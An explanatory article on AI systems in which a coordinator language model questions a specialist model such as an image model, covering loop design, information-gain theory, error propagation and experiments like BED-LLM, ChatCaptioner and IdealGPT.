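# Language models that question specialist models: design, errors and oversight

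## How one model questions another

In some AI systems, one model questions another. A general language model receives a task that depends on something it cannot inspect, such as a photograph, a patient's file or a long table of measurements. It asks a second model, which can inspect the material, questions in ordinary sentences, follows up where the replies leave gaps, and then writes the result. Researchers were pairing chatbots with image models in this way by 2023, and AI companies now offer related systems to software developers.

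A language model is a program that takes text and produces text to follow it, which is how chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies. A vision-language model accepts images as well as text and answers in text. In a questioning system, the *coordinator* is the language model that asks the questions and usually produces the result. The *specialist* is the model it asks, which has an input, a skill or some knowledge that the coordinator lacks. The *hidden input* is whatever the specialist can inspect and the coordinator cannot. Published work also calls the coordinator a questioner, reasoner, orchestrator or executor, and the specialist an answerer, perceiver, observer or advisor.

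### Why split the work

The simplest reason for one model to question another is that it can't process some kinds of input, such as images. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its reasoning, takes only text. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired it with a much smaller model that can process images. The team trained only the smaller model, on about 12,000 questions with sample conversations. This approach also saves money, because a developer can later switch to a better reasoning model without paying for the visual training again. The team also replaced its general image model with Lingshu-7B, which specialises in medical images, to give the general reasoning model access to medical expertise.

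Another reason to divide work among models is the length of the data. In *PublicAgent*, Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025) present a system for answering questions about public data, of which the US government's portal alone lists nearly 300,000 datasets. They argue that a single model doing a whole analysis spreads its attention over an ever longer text, mixes skills that call for different reasoning, and passes on mistakes unnoticed. To protect privacy, a hospital might also let a small model on its own computers read the patient files and send only answers to a larger model elsewhere, although an answer can reveal as much as a file.

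Most leading models now accept images, so the inability to read them matters less than it did in 2023. But a model that accepts images does not always use them. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Context Degradation in Large Multimodal Models*, argue that as a chain of reasoning grows, an image-reading model relies more on the text it has already written and less on the picture. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Look on Demand*, tested one such model on 232 school science questions. It scored 82% with the image but no written hint, and 57% with neither. They take this as a sign that training lets models rely on language instead of images. The result could also arise if many of these multiple-choice questions did not need the picture, so it is only weak evidence for splitting the work between models.

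A model questions the specialist, instead of relying on one description, because no single short description can include every subtle detail needed to answer any question that might come up, according to *Filling the Image Information Gap for VQA* (visual question answering, 2023). Which details matter depends on the task, and sometimes on what the first description reveals.

### The loop, step by step

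Jia and colleagues set out the cycle in a few lines of notation. Let Q be the user's question, I the image, and Hₜ the history, meaning all the questions and answers before turn t. Leaving out the fixed instructions, the coordinator R and the specialist P produce

qₜ = R(Q, Hₜ)

vₜ = P(I, qₜ)

where qₜ is the new question and vₜ the reply. The omissions are informative. The first line has no I in it, so the coordinator knows about the image only what the replies contain. The second has neither Q nor Hₜ, so the specialist works without the user's question and without the conversation so far. Each question therefore has to make sense alone. "What colour is it?" would fail.

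To see how the loop works, suppose a user provides a photograph of a woman on a railway platform and asks how long she must wait for the train to York.

The run begins when ordinary program code gives the coordinator a task instruction, a fixed text containing the user's question and the rules for asking questions. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the coordinator must work out what visual evidence the user's question requires, ask for it, and judge after each reply whether the evidence is sufficient.

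The first question is usually broad, because the coordinator has no information about the photograph yet. Here the question is what the photograph shows. The program sends the question to the specialist with the photograph, and the specialist returns a description of a woman with a suitcase standing under a clock, next to a departure board. The program adds the question and the answer to the history. Because the coordinator keeps no memory between calls, the program then calls it again with the instruction and the whole history.

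The specialist's reply mentioned a clock, so the coordinator can now ask what time the clock shows, which it could not have asked at the start. The specialist answers ten past ten, but the correct time is ten to two. The hands point towards the ten and the two, and the specialist has mistaken the hour hand for the minute hand. The coordinator has only the specialist's sentence, which contains no sign of the error, and it goes on to ask when the next train to York leaves. The specialist correctly reads 14:05 off the board.

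After every reply, the coordinator either asks another question or stops. It writes its choice in a set format, and in Zhang and colleagues' system the program matches the text against a pattern to tell a question from a final answer. Once the history contains a clock time and a departure time, the coordinator stops and concludes that the woman must wait three hours and fifty-five minutes. It subtracts correctly, but the clock was misread and the true wait is fifteen minutes. Asking which number the shorter hand was near might have revealed the error, but the coordinator had little reason to ask.

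The *transcript* is the stored record of such a run, with its questions, answers and actions. Zhang and colleagues say that evidence in sentences has the advantage of being easier to check than the numerical representations inside a single model. That is true for a reader who has the photograph, but nothing in the transcript about the York train looks wrong without it.

### The design choices

In Jia's arrangement, the coordinator doesn't see the image and the specialist doesn't know the task. Other systems divide this information differently. In Huang and colleagues' system, only the specialist starts with the image and the question, so the coordinator has to ask even what the task is. In *Clarification as Supervision* (2025), the specialist reads the question but is told to describe whatever might be relevant to it, not to answer it. In *Seeing with You* (2026), the model that solves the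 problem also has the image, but it works from a written caption and turns to the image only where the caption is inadequate. A specialist that knows the task can pick out the relevant detail, but it can also include its own conclusion in the description. A coordinator that trusts that description then adds nothing. *Seeing with You* includes a prompt to catch this, which has a model flag captions that reveal the answer.

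A coordinator can ask a free question, written as an ordinary sentence, or a structured one, written as a filled-in form or as code. *From Structure to Synergy* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of image-reading models, describes systems in which the language model writes short programs out of functions such as "find" and "exists" and runs them on the image. Structure limits what a coordinator can ask, but it also prevents some badly formed questions. A free question can contain a *false presupposition*, an untrue assumption built into its wording. If the coordinator had asked what colour the woman's hat was when she wore none, the specialist might have named a colour.

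That risk depends on whether the specialist may *abstain* by replying "I don't know" or saying that the question has no answer. Some designers explicitly ask for this, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues did in *ChatGPT Asks, BLIP-2 Answers* (2023), an early example of the loop. In the railway platform example, a reply that the clock was hard to read would have been more useful than a confident "ten past ten".

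Zhang and colleagues provide some figures on the timing and number of questions. They ran four versions of their system on M3CoT, a set of picture questions that need several steps of reasoning. Both models were small and dated from 2024.

| Version | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 45.7% | 24.3 |
| One question to the specialist | 40.0% | 12.4 |
| All questions planned at the start | 40.1% | 23.4 |
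| Always seven steps | 42.7% | 72.5 |

Planning the questions in advance lowered the score about as much as allowing only one question, and saved hardly any time. The specialist image model scores 43.6% when it answers directly, a figure the team took from an earlier paper. If that figure holds under the team's conditions, the full loop beat the specialist alone by about two points, and the other ways of questioning it scored below it.

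One example is meant to show why advance planning fails. The user asks for the primary business of a cake truck in a photograph, and the options include "selling food" and "transporting cake". After receiving a reply that the truck was serving customers, the loop's coordinator asked whether it was serving customers or transporting goods, and then chose correctly. An older method, which fixes its questions beforehand, chose "transporting cake", even though the replies it had collected said that the truck sold baked goods. The mistake came at least partly from the last step of reasoning, so better questions might not have prevented it.

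Huang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from follow-up questions. When they cut the conversation to a single exchange, scores on four tests fell by 0.6 to 1.8 points. The benefit may be smaller because their specialist knows the task from the start and can tailor its first description to it. Shortening the conversation also changed which model gave the answer, from the specialist to the coordinator. To save time, Jia and colleagues limit the conversation to two rounds, with a batch of up to three questions in each.

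The coordinator usually also decides when to stop, within a limit that the designers set, such as five turns for Huang and colleagues or 6,000 tokens (word fragments) of accumulated text for Zhang and colleagues. The fixed seven steps in the table tripled the running time and lowered accuracy by three points. Zhang's team suspects that redundant answers interfere with the reasoning, and each extra answer may also be wrong. Stopping too early can cause errors too. In the York train example, the coordinator stopped as soon as it had two numbers to subtract.

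The last design choice is which model gives the final answer. Jia and colleagues use the coordinator, which reasons better than the specialist but does not receive the image. Huang and colleagues use the specialist, which reasons less well than the coordinator but can check a proposed conclusion against the image.

### Function calls, routing and debate

A *tool call* is language model output that requests that the surrounding program run something. In the standard example from OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model writes a call to get_weather with Paris as the location, the program runs the function and returns a temperature, and the model puts the temperature into a sentence. A schema defines the form of the call in advance, including the names and types of its entries.

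An *agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it work over many steps, choose actions such as tool calls, and keep track of what has happened. According to *A2A and MCP*, the A2A Project's documentation for a protocol that links agents, tools take structured inputs, often keep no memory and tend to finish in one exchange, while agents plan and hold long dialogues.

The questioning loop falls on both sides of this division. A coordinator can reach its specialist through a tool call, and Jia's specialist keeps no more memory than a weather function does. But while a weather function looks up a value or reports an error, a specialist interprets a question and writes an answer. It can therefore misunderstand, overlook something or guess, and its reply looks the same in each case. In Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, a current product, the coordinator doesn't even write the question. It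 only chooses when to consult the specialist, which receives the whole transcript.

Routing sends an entire task to whichever model suits it. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, another developer guide, a triage agent can pass a customer to a billing agent, which takes over the conversation. The guide also describes a manager that calls specialists as tools and remains responsible for the reply. Unlike the triage agent, the manager can read a specialist's answer and ask a second question. OpenAI also advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can. In the system of Montazeri and colleagues, an orchestrator runs four agents in a fixed order rather than one decided through free conversation. The agents clarify the request, find a dataset, analyse it and write the report, and the orchestrator can repeat a stage that fails a check.

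In a debate, several models work on the same problem with the same information, criticise one another's answers and try to agree on one. Each could have answered alone and can check what the others assert. A coordinator cannot check the station clock because it has no access to the photograph. It can rephrase the question, compare the replies for consistency or consult another specialist, but these only give it more reports about the photograph.

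### What each kind of evidence can answer

Zhang's controlled experiment with four versions can show that follow-up questions helped one pair of models on one test, but not that the pair would beat a single stronger model with the same computing budget, or that anyone reading the transcripts would notice the errors.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
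| Theory | How much can questions reveal at best, and how can errors build up? | Whether real models come near the limit |
| Controlled experiments | Does changing one part of the system change the score? | Whether the effect holds for other models and tasks |
| Interactive benchmarks, tests in which a model must ask for the facts | Can a model find out what it needs by asking? | Whether real specialists answer as the test's answerer does |
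| Error tracing | Which model, at which step, caused a wrong result? | How common such failures are in daily use |
| Architecture comparisons | Does the pair beat one model with the same tools and budget? | Which part of the design made the difference |
| Deployed systems | What happens with real users, costs and data? | What would have happened without the specialist |
| Oversight studies | Can a person or another model catch the mistakes? | Whether they would do so under ordinary working conditions |

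## What theory says questions can gain and lose

The coordinator in the York example stopped after three questions. The value of a fourth question depended on how uncertain the coordinator still was and how reliable the reply would be. Information theory combines these two factors in a single number.

### The value of a question

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. If Y is what the coordinator wants to know, and p(y) is the probability it gives to each possible value, the entropy in bits is

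H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Eight equally likely candidates have an entropy of 3 bits, because three perfect yes-or-no answers, each halving the field, would single one out. The *expected information gain* (EIG) of a question q is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after the answer A:

EIG(q) = H(Y | h) − E[H(Y | h, q, A)]

Here h is the history of questions and answers, and E averages over the possible answers according to their probability.

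Suppose a question splits the eight candidates into two groups of four. Either answer leaves four candidates, or 2 bits, so the gain is 1 bit. Asking "Is it number three?" splits them into groups of one and seven. A yes identifies the right candidate but comes only one time in eight, and a no leaves seven candidates, or 2.81 bits. The average gain is about 0.54 bits.

These figures assume that the answers are correct. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, dropped that assumption in a version of the game Battleship. One player, the Captain, asks yes-or-no questions about hidden ships, and another, the Spotter, sees the board and answers. If the Spotter gives the wrong answer with probability ε, and the true answer is yes with probability p, the formula becomes

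EIG(q) = H₂(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H₂(ε)

where H₂(x) is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities x and 1 − x. The first term is the uncertainty of the reply, and the second is the part of it that comes only from the Spotter's mistakes. For the eight candidates, this gives:

| Error rate | Even split (bits) | One against seven (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
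| 20% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A specialist that is right four times out of five gives little more than a quarter as much information per question as a perfect one. At 0.28 bits a question, removing 3 bits of uncertainty, enough to identify one of eight equally likely candidates, would take at least eleven questions instead of three. The coordinator also has to keep the candidates that an answer contradicts. After one question that splits the eight evenly, the four candidates the answer favours have a probability of 20% each and the other four still have 5% each.

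### Asking again

When one answer provides so little information, the coordinator can ask again, but how much a second answer helps depends on how correlated the errors are. Suppose the coordinator starts with even odds between two possibilities and gets two answers that agree, each 80% reliable. If the errors are independent, both answers are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The agreement raises the probability that they are right to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 94%. If the second answer is wrong exactly when the first is, the two always agree, and the probability stays at 80%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability is about 86%.

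Asking the model a second time what the station clock showed would probably have produced "ten past ten" again, because neither the model nor the position of the hands had changed. Asking which number the shorter hand was near requires a different judgement, so any error in that answer is more likely to be independent of an error in the first.

The coordinator could also consult more specialists. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) includes a formula for the variance of the share of correct answers among N models, each with accuracy p and an average correlation ρ between them:

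variance = p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With no correlation, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. When ρ is 0.5, it never falls below half the variance of one model, so any number of such models reduces the variance no more than two independent ones would.

Researchers have found strong correlations between the errors of real models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models in data from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Every pair of models, when both were wrong, chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, and accurate models agreed in their errors more than weak ones did. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Getting a second opinion from another company's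 model may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models used as judges were about as correlated across providers as within one. All three studies used models that could read the same material, so they don't measure how often two image specialists misread the same clock.

### The limit on what answers carry

The *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory, sets an exact limit on what the coordinator can learn from the replies. Let X be the hidden input, T the transcript and R the coordinator's result. The coordinator writes R from T without access to X, so

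I(X; R) ≤ I(X; T)

where I is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Reasoning can lose information about X but can't create any. This also holds when each question depends on earlier answers, because those answers are already in T.

If the specialist would give the same replies whether a photograph shows a clock at ten past ten or at ten to two, the coordinator cannot tell the two photographs apart, however well it reasons.

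The coordinator can still add its own knowledge. If a specialist reports a small brown bird with a red breast in an English garden, the coordinator can conclude that it is a robin, even if the specialist doesn't know the name. The coordinator can also use background knowledge to notice when a reply seems implausible. But if the specialist reports a plausible but wrong colour, the coordinator can't recover the true colour from its knowledge of birds.

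In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) use the inequality to argue against dividing work among models. Let C be everything a single model could read, and M the messages that one model writes from C for another. A predictor with C could write M itself and then do whatever the second model does with it, so the best possible predictor with C is at least as good as the best possible predictor with M.

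The argument compares ideal predictors, and real models may fall well short of them. Tran and Kiela accept that a model may use a long text badly, so well-chosen messages could serve it better than the full text. According to *PACE* (2026), the bound applies in practice only if the total amount of reasoning stays the same and the single model doesn't get worse as its context grows. A questioning loop often pairs a coordinator that can't use the photograph with a specialist that reasons less well. The inequality implies that the pair can't beat an ideal model that has the photograph, but it doesn't imply that either model would do better alone.

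The length of a reply rarely limits how much a specialist can convey. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), one token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, so even a short sentence can hold far more than a yes or no. But the reply loses the specialist's uncertainty. A model that gave "ten past ten" a probability of 55% and "ten to two" 45% may write the same words as one that was sure.

EIG can also undervalue a question because it averages only over the possibilities on the coordinator's own list. If every possibility on the list assumes that the 14:05 to York is running, then "Is the train cancelled?" has only one expected answer and an EIG of zero, even if the departure board shows a cancellation. The coordinator may therefore have missed an important fact even when every remaining question has an EIG near zero. An open question, such as "What else does the board show about the York train?",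 partly remedies this because the specialist can mention something that was not on the list.

### Choosing questions by calculation

Prompting a language model to ask a good question doesn't make it calculate any of this. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, added the calculation to existing models without retraining them. BED stands for Bayesian experimental design, the practice of choosing experiments by what they should reveal. The main test was the game of 20 Questions, in which the questioner had to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing from yes-or-no answers. Each turn has five steps:

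1. The model lists a varied set of candidates that fit the history. It then checks each one against every earlier answer, and the program discards those that conflict and gives the rest equal weight.
2. The model proposes several questions, usually with the instruction to divide the candidates into roughly equal groups.
3. For every pairing of a candidate with a question, the model estimates the probability of each answer. The program uses these estimates to calculate each question's EIG.
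4. The program asks the question with the highest EIG.
5. It adds the answer to the history and begins again, keeping the candidates that still fit.

The calculation in step 3 takes the uncertainty of the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the target were known. In the team's illustration, the questioner knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century. Asking whether he is European scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits, because the candidates divide evenly and each has a clear answer. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal scores only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because knowing who he is would barely make the answer easier to predict. A method that measured only how unpredictable the answers were would rate the two questions about equally.

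The table shows how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, found the target with different methods. Each column covers 100 targets.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asks | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model reasons in writing, then asks | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Program picks the most even split | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| Model picks from BED-LLM's proposed questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
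| BED-LLM without the check on candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Across six models and all three sets, BED-LLM beat simple asking by 37.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain comes from keeping better track of the candidates. The fourth row is a cleaner test of the EIG calculation, because the model there had the same candidates and proposed questions but chose among the questions by its own judgement. Choosing by EIG instead added 22 to 36 points. The calculation helped little when the list of candidates was bad. Without the check on earlier answers, GPT-4o did worse on animals and things than when it simply asked.

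The answerer in these games was a separate model that knew the target and received one question at a time, much like the specialist in Jia and colleagues' loop. BED-LLM kept its advantage when the answerer was a different model from the questioner. But more capable questioners may need less help. Grand and colleagues found that 14.6% of GPT-4o's questions were pointless, with an EIG of zero, and that choosing questions by EIG almost eliminated them. GPT-5, a stronger reasoning model, rarely asked such questions unaided, and its play didn't improve significantly when a program chose its questions or its moves.

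BED-LLM also calculates EIG only one question ahead. *CA-BED* (2026) plans over several turns and beat direct prompting by an average of 21.8 points in similar guessing games, but took 1.8 more turns. Plain EIG also ignores the cost of a question, which matters in medical diagnosis, where an answer may require a scan.

### Training the behaviour into the model

This calculation is slow. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) used 15 candidates and 15 proposed questions. With these settings, the model has to make 225 sets of probability estimates before it asks anything. Their own method, ASIG, uses EIG during training so that the finished model can ask questions without doing this calculation.

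Training starts from a partly played game of 20 Questions. The model plays eight continuations, and the program rewards each one for the EIG of its first question, calculated as in BED-LLM, and for naming the target within three turns. The program then adjusts the model towards the continuations that scored above the group's average. The team left out the EIG reward for the first half of training because early models rarely guessed.

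A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) more than doubled its success rate on animals and plants not seen in training. A 14-billion-parameter model gained only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM and beat the team's version of it on animals, though the larger one did worse than that version on plants. The team hasn't yet separated the effects of the two rewards, so the gain may come more from guessing earlier than from asking better questions. Very little of the gain transferred to MediQ, a test in which the model questions a simulated patient. The smaller model's accuracy there rose from 46.7% to 47.6% and the larger one's from 54.1% to 54.2%.

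Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on three puzzles to imitate a conventional program that tracks probabilities and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In one puzzle, the model had to work out three hidden logic circuits from 18 queries, and its success rate rose from 0% to 93%. In another, it had to guess a secret word, and the average number of attempts fell from 32 to 3.4.

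For two of the puzzles, copying the program's questions wasn't enough. When the model learned only the questions and final choices, it needed 19 attempts to guess a word and picked a simulated user's favourite film 8.5% of the time. When it also learned to write down the program's beliefs before each move, the film figure rose to 34.5%. To find the cause, the team gave the model trained without beliefs the program's questions and answers about films, and its success hardly changed. They then used an ideal calculation to choose a film from the model's transcript, which recovered much of the program's success. The model had obtained useful answers but had failed to work out what they implied. Grand and colleagues saw something similar in Battleship, where better questions barely improved the aim of two weaker models until a program also chose their shots. EIG measures what an ideal reader could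 learn from the reply, so the coordinator may learn much less than a high EIG suggests.

In Li and colleagues' tests, a model that had learned two of the puzzles did no better on the third than an untrained model.

### Bad beliefs and bad answers

A system like BED-LLM calculates every EIG from the model's own probabilities, which can be badly wrong. Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 times for a famous person who fitted the questions and answers so far in a game, and most replies named the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. In another game, GPT-4o-mini still listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after the answers had established that the target was a man.

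Overconfidence can reverse the ranking of questions. Suppose the coordinator wrongly gives one of the eight equally likely candidates from the earlier example a probability of 93% and the others 1% each. It calculates that asking about the favourite would gain 0.37 bits and an even split 0.24, so it asks about the favourite. The even split would actually gain 1 bit, and asking about the favourite 0.54. The coordinator also calculates its remaining uncertainty as 0.56 bits when it is really 3, so it is likely to stop too soon.

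Better beliefs seem to improve the choice of questions. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) compared systems on choosing which biology experiment to run next. A system that combined EIG with a model trained to give calibrated probabilities extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best prompted model, although the two tied on one of the datasets.

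Wrong answers cause lasting errors if the coordinator treats them as certain. BED-LLM discards any candidate that makes an earlier answer seem too unlikely, so one clear but false reply can remove the true target. In about 2% of word games, Li and colleagues' model dropped the secret word from its written list by mistake and could not recover, repeating one wrong guess until its attempts ran out.

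Grand and colleagues allow for a fixed error rate, which is safer, but the rate varies with the question. As a Spotter, GPT-4o answered 72.8% of simple questions correctly but only 60.4% of those that depended on context or were vague. If its errors fall equally on yes and no, an evenly split simple question yields up to 0.16 bits and a harder one up to 0.03. A coordinator that assumes the same reliability for both may choose the harder question for its slightly more even split and gain almost no information. Grand and colleagues suggest estimating each Spotter's reliability during play. For an image specialist, the estimate would also have to vary with the question, since a model that names colours well may read clocks badly.

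### How errors add up

A result usually depends on several answers, any of which may be wrong. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a limit on how fast the risk grows. Suppose n workers each do a separate part of a task, each errs with probability p, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. Banu defines the error amplification factor, A, as the whole system's probability of failure divided by p. If nobody checks the work,

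P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np, so A ≤ n

If a central hub reads all the outputs and catches each error with probability d,

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ ≤ np(1 − d), so A ≤ n(1 − d)

In Banu's example, three programs each write part of a software change and err 10% of the time. Without review, the combined change fails 27.1% of the time, so the amplification factor A is 2.71. A reviewer that catches half the errors reduces the failure rate to 14.3% and A to 1.43. These are design calculations. Amplification factors from benchmarks follow the same order, but Banu warns against treating them as estimates of n or d.

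The baseline is one worker doing one part. A single model that did all three parts with the same error rate on each part would also fail 27.1% of the time. The bound therefore describes the risk of a task with many parts, and it doesn't show that dividing the parts among models increases that risk.

In a questioning loop, the coordinator is the hub, and the specialist's answers take the place of the workers' outputs. If a task needs five correct answers and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 41%. If the coordinator catches half of the errors, the chance that at least one gets through is 23%.

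The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely when one specialist gives all five answers about one photograph. The limit of np holds whether or not they are independent. Shared errors can even reduce the risk, because if the five answers are always right or wrong together, the chance of failure is 10%. But shared errors also lower d, because a coordinator without the photograph finds errors mainly through contradictions, and answers that are wrong in the same way may not contradict one another.

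Follow-up questions create another kind of dependence. If a specialist reports a hat that isn't there, the next question may be about the hat's colour, and the reply will probably be wrong too. The error rate in a real conversation can then exceed the p that a developer measured on separate questions, and a bound calculated from that p will be too low.

A constant detection rate is even less realistic. The coordinator can notice an error if the specialist says that the platform is empty and later describes a woman standing on it, but the misread clock contradicted nothing. Suppose the coordinator catches 90% of the errors in four answers and none in the fifth, the clock reading. The average detection rate is 72%, and the bound on A is 1.4, of which the fifth answer accounts for 1.0. Checking the other four more carefully would barely reduce the risk, while an independent reading of the clock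 could remove most of it.

The data-processing inequality explains why some detection rates are zero. When the wrong answers exactly match what an accurate specialist would say about another ordinary photograph, the coordinator has no evidence of an error. Banu's formula also leaves out the coordinator's own mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer or making an error when subtracting one time from another. It overstates the risk when some answers don't affect the result. For example, a mistake about the colour of the suitcase would not have changed the waiting time for the York train.

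## Experiments with image models as specialists

The bounds on error amplification depend on how often the specialist is wrong. Image captioning is a good task for measuring this error rate because a person can check every answer against the picture. Zhu and colleagues did so in 2023 with ChatCaptioner, in which ChatGPT questioned a specialist image model, BLIP-2, and then wrote a caption. Both models are long out of date, but the experiment is useful for studying how errors pass from one model to the other because the team scored BLIP-2's answers and ChatGPT's captions separately.

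### ChatCaptioner

Before each question, the program gave ChatGPT a task instruction, the log of earlier questions and answers, and a short cue for the next question. Under the instruction, ChatGPT had to find out as much as possible about an image by asking one question at a time, without answering the questions itself. The instruction and the cue both discouraged yes-or-no questions, whose answers carry at most one bit of information. This reduced their share from 33% to 2%.

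Each conversation had ten questions. The first was always "Describe the image in detail", and ChatGPT wrote the other nine. Unlike the specialist in Jia and colleagues' loop, BLIP-2 also received the conversation log, so it could interpret questions that referred to earlier answers. However, the log exposed it to its own earlier mistakes.

ChatGPT sometimes invented an answer to the question it had just asked. These invented answers always began with "Answer:", as entries in the log did, so the program deleted everything from that word onwards. This kept guesses by ChatGPT, which had no access to the image, from entering the log as observations. After the tenth answer, ChatGPT was instructed to summarise what it had learned in a few sentences, without adding information or using answers of "no" or "not sure".

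The team tested ChatCaptioner on 100 photographs, 100 artworks and 100 images from the web. Paid raters chose the most informative of four captions: ChatCaptioner's, BLIP-2's, the image's original caption, and a fake one included to check the raters. ChatCaptioner received 65% of the votes, BLIP-2 18.8% and the original captions 16.2%. On another 200 photographs with 1,154 labelled objects, ChatCaptioner's captions mentioned 586 and BLIP-2's mentioned 383.

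These tests compare asking BLIP-2 ten questions with asking it for one short caption. They show that BLIP-2 could report much more than it included in its first description. A fixed list of ten questions might have produced a similar gain, so the tests don't show that ChatGPT chose its questions well.

Some models could not do the questioner's job. ChatGPT averaged 8.98 different questions out of nine, while two smaller models, FLAN-T5 and OPT, averaged about two and kept repeating them. The original GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, asked nothing relevant. The team concluded that a questioner might need instruction training and at least tens of billions of parameters. Li and colleagues have since trained a model with 8 billion parameters to ask useful questions, so the size requirement no longer holds.

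### Right captions from wrong answers

Other raters checked the answers and captions against the images. When a caption was wrong, they also judged whether a wrong answer from BLIP-2 was the cause.

| Images | Correct answers | Correct captions | Wrong captions due to BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 64% | 77% | 100% |
| Artworks | 73% | 78% | 82% |
| Web images | 63% | 88% | 100% |
| Average | 66.7% | 81% | 94% |

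The captions were right more often than the answers they came from, which seems odd. If ten answers were independent and each had a 67% chance of being right, all ten would be right less than 2% of the time.

Correlated errors can explain part of the difference. If BLIP-2 made most of its mistakes on a few difficult images, many conversations would contain no mistakes. But even if every conversation were either entirely right or entirely wrong, only 67% would be entirely right. For the figure to reach 81%, raters must have accepted some captions from conversations that contained wrong answers.

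The summary may have left out the specialist's wrong answers. ChatGPT would have had to drop wrong answers more often than right ones, perhaps because they were vague or contradicted the rest of the log. If it had dropped answers at random, even a caption based on a single answer would have been right only 67% of the time. The raters may also have been lenient, accepting a caption that described the scene correctly but got the material of a basket wrong. In that case, many of the specialist's errors are still in the captions. Web images had the least accurate answers and the most accurate captions, which fits either explanation. Distinguishing between the two would require checking each statement in each caption.

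The 94% figure suggests that ChatGPT added few errors when it wrote the summary. But it contributed to some of BLIP-2's mistakes by asking questions that could not be answered from the image.

To reduce guessing, the team told BLIP-2 to say when it didn't know. BLIP-2 had guessed a young male when asked the age and sex of the person in a picture of two hands, but with this instruction it replied that it didn't know. It abstained on 147 of 1,800 questions. People who looked at the images judged 88 of these unanswerable, and BLIP-2 would have got another 30 wrong. The abstentions therefore avoided 118 bad answers but also lost 29 good ones. BLIP-2 still gave 674 wrong answers, so the instruction prevented only about 15% of the errors.

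Newer image models are more accurate but don't reliably abstain when they should. In one set of tests in *TRAPSBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained in 8.3% of the cases that called for it, while the older and less accurate Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained in 67.3%. In another set, the two models were close, at 66.2% and 69.9%. A developer therefore can't use a specialist's general accuracy to predict how reliably it will abstain.

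### Asking until confident

ChatCaptioner always asked ten questions, no matter how much it had already learned. *IdealGPT* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2023) let the system decide when it had enough evidence to answer a user's question. It split the coordinator's work between a questioner and a reasoner, both ChatGPT with different prompts, and used BLIP-2 as the answerer.

The questioner starts with the user's question, the possible answers and a short caption. It writes several simpler questions, and BLIP-2 answers each one separately. The reasoner then reads all the evidence and either chooses an answer or writes that it is not sure and explains what is missing. In that case, the program passes the explanation to the questioner, which writes more questions. The loop ends when the reasoner chooses an answer or after four rounds. The average was 1.8 rounds.

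In one example, the system had to decide whether two people in a picture were dating. The first answers established who was present and what they were doing, which was not enough to decide. The questioner then asked about the pair's expressions and body language. BLIP-2 described the two people as sad and distant, and the reasoner chose an answer.

The system scored 50.7% on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about scenes with people, where guessing would give 25%. The best image model that answered directly without training for the test scored 40.6%, and a model trained for it scored 84.0%.

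On a sample of 500 questions, accuracy was 49.2% with one round, 53.2% with up to two and 55.8% with up to four. The source of the first caption mattered about as much. Replacing BLIP-2's captions with those of MiniGPT-4, another image model, reduced the four-round score from 55.8% to 48.4%, slightly below the one-round score with BLIP-2's captions. MiniGPT-4 wrote longer captions with more information but also more mistakes, which misled both the questioner and the reasoner.

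The sample was small, so differences of two or three points between versions may be chance. It was also easier than the full set, on which the same system scored five points lower. The stopping rule can also fail, because the reasoner may judge wrong answers to be sufficient and consistent.

### Filtering the answers

*Filling the Image Information Gap for VQA* adds a separate check on the answers. GPT-3.5 reads a caption and the user's question and writes three more questions at once, so none depends on another's answer. BLIP-2 answers them, and GPT-3.5 turns each question and answer into a statement. A small trained network then scores how much each statement should help. The program keeps only statements that score at least as high as the user's question, and a language model uses them to answer that question.

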